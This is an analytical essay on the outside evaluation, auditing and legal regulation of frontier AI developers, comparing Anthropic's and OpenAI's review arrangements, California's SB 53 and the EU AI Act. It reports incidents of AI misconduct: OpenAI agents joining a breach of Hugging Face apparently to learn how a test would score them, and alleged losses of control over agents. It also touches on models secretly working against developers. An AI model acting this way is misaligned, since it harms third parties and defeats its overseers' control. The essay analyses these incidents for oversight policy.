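The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can do work that few private testers could afford. It spent five months building Zero Energy, the hardened network described above, and the results supported OpenAI's rating of Astra as Critical. But AISI didn't publish them until 1 December, three months after OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Developers sometimes rely on bodies like AISI for tests they don't run themselves, as Anthropic did for chemical weapons in 2025.

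### Reviewing the full report

A reviewer who reads the developer's unredacted report can check whether its conclusion follows from the evidence. In 2025, METR did this for Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. It also received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. For its updated review of the research section in the February 2026 Risk Report, METR read five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

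These reviews produced disagreements. METR thought the February argument was inadequate, and later found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Someone who read only the public reports could have suspected either problem but would have found it hard to argue for it convincingly.

A review like this can probably catch an honest mistake, but it is less likely to catch a deliberate omission, because reviewers mostly see what the company hands over or what they think to request. Companies are also more tempted to leave something out when the stakes are higher, so a method that worked well on low-risk models may work worse on dangerous ones.

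METR has also reviewed several companies at once, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for a release, when pressure on everyone is greatest. METR could disclose only the private information that the companies approved, so the public version may leave out some of the most revealing evidence.

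### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic has published the most detailed rules for such reviews, which other developers could use as a starting point.

| Question | Rule in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| When is a review compulsory? | When a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted" |
| Who else can require one? | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, for all or part of a report, in public or in private |
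| Who chooses the reviewer? | Anthropic, after consulting the Board and with the Trust's approval |
| Who qualifies? | People experienced in testing for dangerous abilities and tendencies, with incentives to be candid |
| What counts as a conflict of interest? | A financial interest in Anthropic, or family, romantic or household ties to anyone there |
| What do reviewers see? | Everything except what Anthropic must withhold by law or to protect its legal rights |
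| How long do they have? | Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days |
| What must they cover? | Whether the information is sufficient, the quality of the reasoning, disagreements, ways to reduce risk, and the redactions |
| What may they publish? | Anything except confidential information, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct |

The bans on financial interests and personal ties both cover the reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in its hierarchy. But the ban on personal ties doesn't mention close friendships, past employment at Anthropic or hopes of a future job there, which are probably more common in a small field than shared households.

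Reviewers must also judge the redactions without revealing the redacted content. They say whether they agree with Anthropic's stated reasons for redacting, whether the redactions balance the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements. The last of these is especially useful because readers who learn that a reviewer's disagreement depends on a redacted passage know not to rely on the public argument.

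Outside review is compulsory only in a very narrow case, when a model is "highly capable" and the report on it is "significantly redacted". A model is "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. A report is "significantly redacted" if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the Board or the Trust judges that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. A heavily redacted report on a model that could help build biological weapons would therefore not need outside review unless Anthropic concluded that the model also crossed the automated research threshold.

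Anthropic's November announcement may not have changed this, because it concerned models the company expected to build and not Claude Mythos 5.2. Read literally, the policy would not require a review of a report that covered only Mythos 5.2 and weaker models. Anthropic has so far done more than these two conditions require, since METR reviewed its February and August reports when the company had not yet concluded that any model was highly capable.

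In its assessment of version 3.0, GovAI criticised the narrow trigger and wrote that Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework". Anthropic's explanation is that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this work. GovAI replied that a promise to work with such organisations would help create them. Anthropic has since met part of the criticism with an April revision, recorded on its page of policy updates, that let the Trust request reviews and approve the reviewers.

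Timing and the division of work could still weaken a review. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the Board and the Trust do, so their comments may arrive 37 days after those bodies have seen it. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. Anthropic says it will work towards finishing external reviews before the Board and Trust begin theirs. Anthropic may also divide a report among several specialists. A biologist might rely on safeguards described in a chapter that a security expert reviews. If the security expert doesn't know how much the biologist relies on them, nobody may notice that the overall argument fails, so at least one reviewer should read the whole report.

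OpenAI's framework never requires outside testing or advice. If OpenAI decides that a release calls for deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". It will have outsiders test its safeguards if it thinks the release warrants this and high-quality testing is available. Its Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for an opinion. OpenAI has used outside testers for years, so its usual practice is stronger than this wording suggests. But the framework would allow it to skip them in a hurried release, when a second opinion would be most valuable.

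### What a procedural audit finds

Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The review will not judge whether the company's decisions were right. An auditor might find lapses like those Anthropic found in its own review in October 2024.

| Lapse | How an auditor could find it | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
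| It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline | Compare two dates | Extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, which may have required an update | Compare the tests with the policy | Clarified the policy |
| Some tests lacked basic elicitation | Read the test software and transcripts | Began tracking such gaps |
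| Tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin | Ask how the results support the margin | Changed the policy to acknowledge the problem |

The missing techniques included *best-of-N*, which keeps the best of several attempts, and *chain-of-thought prompting*, which has the model reason in writing before it answers.

The three-day delay was the easiest lapse to find and the least important. Anthropic says the delay let its staff improve their elicitation, so meeting the deadline could have produced worse tests. An auditor who only counts breaches would treat the delay as equal to the missing elicitation techniques, even though their absence could have hidden a dangerous ability. Finding that second lapse also takes expertise in elicitation, which a general auditing firm may lack.

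Anthropic dealt with three of the four lapses at least partly by changing the policy. Each change may have been sensible, but a company can also get a better result in its next audit by writing rules that are easier to meet. An auditor could guard against this by also stating whether the company would have complied with the previous version.

### Investigating after an incident

An investigation can establish how a model behaved in a situation that nobody had designed to test its behaviour. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examined what OpenAI's agents had done. They found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents' main motive was apparently to learn how the test would score them, which no test of ability would have revealed.

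OpenAI gave the investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The three investigators would each have had to read nearly 3,900 a day to cover them all on site.

They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report says have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Investigators who must work this way can reread a random sample of the material themselves and publish the agents' error rate, so that readers know how far to trust a count like 700.

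Even an excellent investigation covers only incidents that somebody has noticed, and it depends on the company having kept good records and being willing to share them. In July 2026, METR published a list of the questions that investigators should answer and the access they might need. Developers should agree to terms like these in advance, because a company dealing with an embarrassing breach has good reasons to offer less.

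### The pledges to host evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". By early December, Anthropic had one broad arrangement of this kind and OpenAI had agreed to several much narrower ones.

Six METR staff now have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can request only limited redactions, of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may describe these redactions and say whether it thinks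 they are justified. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, which overlapped with the start of this arrangement, is the most substantial result so far. It drew on internal data and interviews that were not available in public documents. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement on much of it.

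Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established process, and that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Six people can't read everything, but they can still find a good deal by sampling. Suppose a company makes 500 safety decisions in a quarter, ten of them bad. If the evaluators pick 50 at random, they have about a 65% chance of including at least one bad decision, but if the company picks the 50, the chance could be zero. Letting evaluators choose what to examine may therefore matter more than adding a few staff.

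On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements that give assessors much less of this freedom. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Two reports, with possible redactions |
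| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is under discussion | Not announced | Not announced |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Findings, but none about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not announced | Lessons from the work, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

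These are useful questions for skilled organisations to study. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within its selected training run, and OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But the assessors have less access than employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to speak to employees. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

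OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. These are reasonable points in defence of a pilot, but they don't explain why Altman promised more in September.

The choice of subjects leaves a larger gap. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that OpenAI's September plan for outside assessment listed four areas: safety cases, critical safeguards, dangerous abilities and serious misalignment incidents. The first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they won't check OpenAI's ratings of its models' dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The public record leaves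 it unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development at Critical, and these assessments aren't set to resolve that.

### Grading public documents

Anyone can read the frameworks and system cards, and careful readers have found faults in them. They spotted the ambiguity in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and METR's comparison of frameworks showed how many companies had not committed to eliciting a model's full ability. Reviewing documents this way takes few resources, needs nobody's permission and covers companies that refuse all other checks.

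Grading what a company publishes can't establish whether the company did what it wrote. It can also penalise candour, because a company that publishes its weak results gives graders more to criticise than one that publishes only general promises. Graders can reduce this problem by giving no credit for a missing detail and full credit for a disclosed one, even if it is unflattering.

### Levels of assurance

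A company can call its model "independently assessed" after any of these checks, so readers need a way to tell how thorough the check was. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, proposed four AI Assurance Levels. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

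UA.News describes a different scale at Anthropic, with three levels of access. Organisations at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the highest level.

Anthropic's levels describe what an evaluator may see and publish, while AVERI's are meant to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. Good access can increase that confidence but doesn't guarantee it. The Hugging Face investigators had rare access to an incident, but they spent only six days on site and relied heavily on AI analysis, which limits how much confidence their findings deserve. A high level of assurance also doesn't mean a high level of safety, though readers could confuse the two. For example, an auditor might be very confident that Heron's safety case is wrong.

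### Who pays and who chooses

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Few other evaluators could afford to turn down fees, but METR can because it has other funding. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

Outside assessors can have close commercial ties to a developer, as Goodfire does to OpenAI. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He considers Goodfire's assessment much like contract work for OpenAI. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, and its help may well make training safer. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes its work a weaker check on OpenAI's judgement.

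Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR's list of its assessments includes three done without a company's involvement, all of open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. With closed models, an evaluator who offends the developer may lose early access to the next one. There is some evidence that this hasn't happened to METR, since Anthropic gave it much deeper access five months after it criticised the February report. But it is easier for a company to be generous to a critic who still thinks the overall risk is low.

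To limit dependence, Anthropic's policy states that reviewers should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on continued work with AI companies. A team that gets 90% of its income from AI companies would apparently still qualify.

Letting a developer choose its reviewer can also bias the result, even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose five qualified reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of accepting a weak report. A developer that picks one at random has a 30% chance of approval. If it can find out all five reviewers' views before choosing, it has an 83% chance of finding at least one who would approve. The Trust's power to reject a reviewer helps, but Anthropic still proposes the candidates. It would be better for an independent body to assign reviewers and pay them from a fund that every developer contributes to. Anthropic's policy says that the best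 arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate.

### Why developers limit access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. These are real concerns, and outside organisations can add to the security risk. In two incidents earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public AI models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

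Such risks are a good reason to have evaluators work on the company's premises and computers, but a much weaker reason to hide internal discussions from evaluators who already work there under a duty of confidentiality.

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing what employees tell its assessors unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks, but it also lets the company block a true statement that Apollo has no other way to prove. Apollo can still tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

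Employees may also say less than the rules allow. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. One of them had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. Mowshowitz argues that the firings, justified or not, could discourage others from speaking to assessors. OpenAI could reassure employees by promising in writing not to punish anyone for answering an assessor's questions in good faith.

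Developers also want time before an assessor publishes. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports a principle that companies should have time to fix what assessors find. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use. But if an assessor finds that a company misjudged whether a model was safe to release, a delay mainly keeps that information from people already exposed to the risk.

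## What the law requires developers to publish and have audited

Outside evaluators mostly see what a developer agrees to show them, and nobody can enforce a purely voluntary framework. Since 2025, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned parts of these frameworks into legal duties. The American laws mainly require a developer to write, publish and follow a framework, and they let the company decide most of its contents.

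### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, the bill SB 1047, in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which companies design their own ways of managing risk and the government gets the means to check their claims. SB 53, which follows this approach, took effect on 1 January 2026.

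California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

| What a large developer must do | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and comply with it | Review yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days | Public |
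| Summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | By the time it releases a new model | Public |
| Summarise its assessments of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the urgent cases |

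SB 53 requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. The law doesn't prescribe any test or require an outsider to test the model or audit the developer. A developer could probably meet the requirement on outside assessment by explaining that it rarely uses any.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for a breach of SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The penalty covers only large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

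Members of the public can report an incident, but they can't use public records law to read the reports companies file. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary of these reports. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities.

### New York, Illinois and the new auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed SB 315, which, unlike SB 53, requires an independent audit every year from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks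 and incident reporting.

Compulsory audits need qualified auditors, and California passed two laws in September 2026 to help provide them. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 covers "independent verification organizations", which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes as "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. Technology trade associations opposed SB 813. Neither law appears to require frontier developers to hire an auditor, so for now California will have no general duty to do so.

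### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, including by simulating attacks, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The Act states these duties briefly, and the safety and security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Signatories must write a framework, give it to the EU's AI Office, and send the office a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way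 that it meets the Act's requirements.

The AI Office has stronger powers than California's agencies. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Since August 2026, its parent body, the European Commission, has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

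The public sees less under the EU's system than under California's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's full framework under California law but only the "publicly available summary" of the one it maintains for the EU. European officials can therefore check details that are unavailable to outside researchers.

### Two definitions of a disaster

OpenAI now works with two definitions of severe harm. Its Preparedness Framework sets the minimum at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses.

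The second definition is close to SB 53's, but SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths. It also covers only three kinds of conduct by a model: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; and evading the control of its developer or user.

The table applies the three definitions to invented events in which the model contributed materially and the developer could have foreseen the risk.

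| Event | Preparedness Framework | SB 53 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a chemical attack that kills 200 people | No | Yes | Yes |
| A similar attack seriously injures 60 people and kills nobody | No | Yes | Not by its figures |
| An unsupervised AI agent steals $3 billion from a bank | No | Yes | Yes |
| A gang directs a cyberattack with a model's help, and 5,000 people die | Yes | No | Yes |
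| A model helps with 100 separate poisonings that kill 30 people each | Yes | No | Not by its figures |
| A panic started by AI agents wipes $500 billion off share prices | Probably | No | Not by its figures |

The fourth event is essentially Heron's threat model. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful oversight, but here the extortionists choose the target and run the attack. Heron's developer could therefore leave attacks like this one on water utilities out of its California framework. OpenAI's legal framework covers them because its cyber category includes making attacks easier for people.

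The poisonings fall outside SB 53 because no single incident harms more than 50 people, although 3,000 die in total. The fall in share prices doesn't count because the law excludes lost equity value. The last column reads "not by its figures" because OpenAI gives its numbers as examples of severe harm, so it could decide to include these events anyway.

SB 53 also excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous advice by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot would have given it too. The exclusion is similar to Google's baseline for biological and chemical weapons.

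The much lower figures in OpenAI's legal framework have had little effect on its thresholds. Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons uses nearly the same words as High in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 for cyberattack uses nearly the same words as Critical. If those thresholds were right for harms that kill thousands, one would expect at least some to be lower for harms that kill 51. Perhaps the original thresholds were already low enough, since a novice with a known chemical weapon could easily kill 50 people. OpenAI doesn't explain why it kept nearly the same wording.

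### A rule that the company writes itself

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework but doesn't set how strict the framework must be. Suppose Heron's developer has promised not to release any model that takes over the practice network in three or more of ten runs, and Heron now does so in four. If the developer releases Heron anyway, the Attorney General can sue. If it first raises the limit to six, it can release Heron lawfully, as long as it publishes the new limit and a justification within 30 days of the change.

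A promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is harder to break than a precise one, so the law gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. The annual audits in Illinois won't remove that incentive if auditors check only whether a company followed its framework.

The duty to publish changes still has some value, because a company that weakens a limit just before a release has to defend the change in public, where its employees, customers and competitors will read the explanation. But SB 53 wouldn't have prevented a change like Anthropic's in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did, since Anthropic published that change and its reasons anyway.

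A company can also choose which of its documents the law applies to. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. One of these is the promise to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent promise. It says only that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development".

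An Attorney General who thought OpenAI had broken the promise to halt would therefore have difficulty using the duty to comply. A court might still treat both frameworks as binding, because OpenAI describes them as together setting out its practices. The Attorney General could also try using SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which applies wherever the company makes them. The ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would protect a company that sincerely misread its own policy.

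OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the company presents material changes to a board committee "for oversight". Lawyers are a sensible choice to manage a legal document, but their usual job is to reduce the company's legal exposure, which gives them little reason to write a strict threshold. The EU's system handles this better, at least on paper, because the AI Office can conclude that a framework is too weak even if the company has followed it fully.

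### The Hugging Face breach and the lawsuit

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a little over six months after SB 53 took effect, but it isn't clear that the law required OpenAI to report the breach. Most of the incidents that SB 53 requires developers to report involve death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale described above. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to make it do so. The agents did defeat OpenAI's controls, but it's debatable whether they used deception and what the test was designed to elicit.

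In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and its title page doesn't cite SB 53. The older laws let the state ask a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines.

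The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring that it did not provide. If the court accepts this argument, a company's voluntary safety promises could become enforceable even where no AI law requires them. That would make written promises more reliable but also give companies another reason to promise less.

The complaint also claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company has refused to give the state details of all the incidents. No court has tested these claims yet. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson objects that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found. That may be true, and if so, the state should be as interested in the other companies' incidents as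 in OpenAI's.

### Carnegie's assessment and California's next proposals

The most thorough assessment of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published on 10 November, a few days before the lawsuit. In it, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step that should not be the last, and see its main purpose as producing evidence. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Information from companies should help them decide what to do next.

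The report recommends that California strengthen the system of people and organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also identifies choices the state must make early, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

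This judgement is fair but incomplete. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence, and it has worked badly if the Attorney General needs subpoenas to find out how often a company lost control of its agents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the state's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. They did the work before they moved, and such moves are hard to avoid because few people understand these laws.

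Eight days later Newsom presented a much more demanding plan, which his administration had prepared with four outside experts. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the main change is that the state would set baseline standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* gives more of the details:

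- The state would license the independent verification organisations and could revoke a licence. It would consider assigning them to companies itself.
- Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, instead of 15 days.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors, whom legislators had dropped from SB 53, and to former employees.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could limit that use.

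The state could also order a company to shut down a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, and the company could then challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

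None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Federal testing without published criteria

The federal government has no comparable law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days could be longer than many outside testers get, but taking part is voluntary. The White House finished the framework for these tests by early August, and CBS News reported in September that it had kept the framework confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a company took part.

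OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". Without the criteria, outsiders can't tell whether Astra passed a demanding test, an easy one, or went through a review that no model could fail. The government has good reasons to keep some details secret, such as the questions it asks about weapons, but it could still publish which dangers it tests for, who does the testing and what happens after a bad result.

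On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in which the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The Associated Press reported that Trump called it an agreement to "self-police". The accord goes further than SB 53 by promising an outside auditor, but it is voluntary and has no legal means of enforcement, so a company that appointed a weak auditor, or none, would face no penalty under it.

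Congress could replace these arrangements, but it would probably need the president's agreement. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it needs to reach a final vote. But overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees more hope for narrower bipartisan measures, such as compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

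A federal law could also be weaker than the state laws it replaced, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues against simply copying California's text and calls for giving federal agencies the power to set and enforce safety standards.

### Should governments set the thresholds?

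The best reason for government thresholds is that they bind a company's competitors too. Among the companies it covers, a legal threshold largely removes the collective action problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, but the problem remains with developers abroad. A legal threshold would also stop a company from weakening a limit just as its own model approached it.

Government examiners have another advantage over auditors whom companies choose and pay. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. An examiner with a legal right of access doesn't need to be invited back, and can compare incidents at several companies that would never share their records with one another.

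The objection is that the tests are too immature to write into law. Benchmarks saturate quickly and often contain mistakes. Scores can also depend heavily on the harness, as Astra's did. A legal limit on scores would then mean little unless the law also specified the harness. Requiring a bad test may be worse than requiring none, because a company that passes it can claim to have done everything the law requires.

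SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could go out of date in this way. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would need only about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, so an equally capable model would fall outside the law after one year. An early draft let the Attorney General update the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass them.

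This is a strong argument against putting test scores in a statute, but a weak one against government thresholds in general. Legislators are well placed to decide how much harm is too much, who may inspect a company and who can order it to stop, none of which depends on a benchmark. An agency could then choose the tests, publish its reasons and replace a test when it stops working, without waiting for a new law.

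The arrangement needs officials who understand elicitation, statistics and hacking well enough to disagree with a developer's experts, and governments will have to compete with developers to hire such people. California's plan would leave much of the technical work to licensed organisations, which would turn the state's standards into test procedures. That could work if the state assigns the organisations to companies. If companies choose their own, organisations with easier tests will have an advantage in winning clients.
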